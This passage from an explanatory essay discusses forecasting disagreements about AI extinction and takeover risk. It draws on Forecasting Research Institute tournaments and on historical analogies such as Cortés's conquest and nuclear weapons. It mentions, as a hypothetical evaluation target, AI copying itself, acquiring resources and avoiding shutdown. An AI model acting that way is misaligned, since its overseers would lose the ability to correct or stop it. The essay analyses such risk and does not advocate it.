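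The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* traces part of this gap to the groups' starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. Many thought that AI might remain a tool, with effects like the internet's, and that people would adopt it slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. These starting points resemble the technology and evolution analogies. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the worried group to the claim that people would survive alongside something smarter.

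The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The worried group gave a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2 percent. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Even if Hanson is right about growth, people will still disagree about what it implies for takeover.

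One of the most useful questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether evaluators such as METR would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant.

In an earlier and larger tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about global risks, 38 of which had known answers by September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI results that occurred on four tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

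This counts against assuming that AI's abilities will improve slowly, but it doesn't show that the worried group is right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a formula that extended existing trends. The most accurate forecasters also didn't favor any particular view about long-term risk. Most of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or events that rarely happen, where extending a trend works well, so the formula's success is weak evidence about a possible break in trend like the arrival of farming.

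Experts and superforecasters may seem to disagree less about lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which both groups thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction or a takeover, so people who prefer different precedents can still agree on this forecast.

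### One counterexample or a fair sample

An analogy can be useful without predicting anything. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and found that many of the lessons do not depend on the two technologies being alike. For example, Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security, which is a reason to doubt plans that rely on keeping an AI breakthrough secret. Tlaxcala's mistake can serve as a warning in the same way.

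People who forecast with an analogy may be trying to refute a claim that something is impossible or to estimate a probability. A single case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. Cortés's conquest is a counterexample to the claim that a force can overthrow a society only if it starts out stronger than that society. Human evolution is a counterexample to the claim that modest changes to a brain can never have enormous effects, and electricity is a counterexample to the claim that a revolutionary technology must transform the economy at once.

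The case has to match the claim, however. Cortés's conquest does not refute the claim that a small force with a modest advantage can't defeat healthy, united opponents. We also learn almost nothing about probability from a refutation, because an outcome we know to be possible could have a chance of one in three or one in a million.

To estimate a probability from past cases, we need to choose the cases without regard to their outcomes, so that failures are included. For conquest, we would need a complete list of expeditions. For technology, researchers already have dozens of cases, but none of those technologies could form plans or copy itself. For evolution, researchers can't count how often a species as intelligent as humans takes over its planet, because they know of only one such species.
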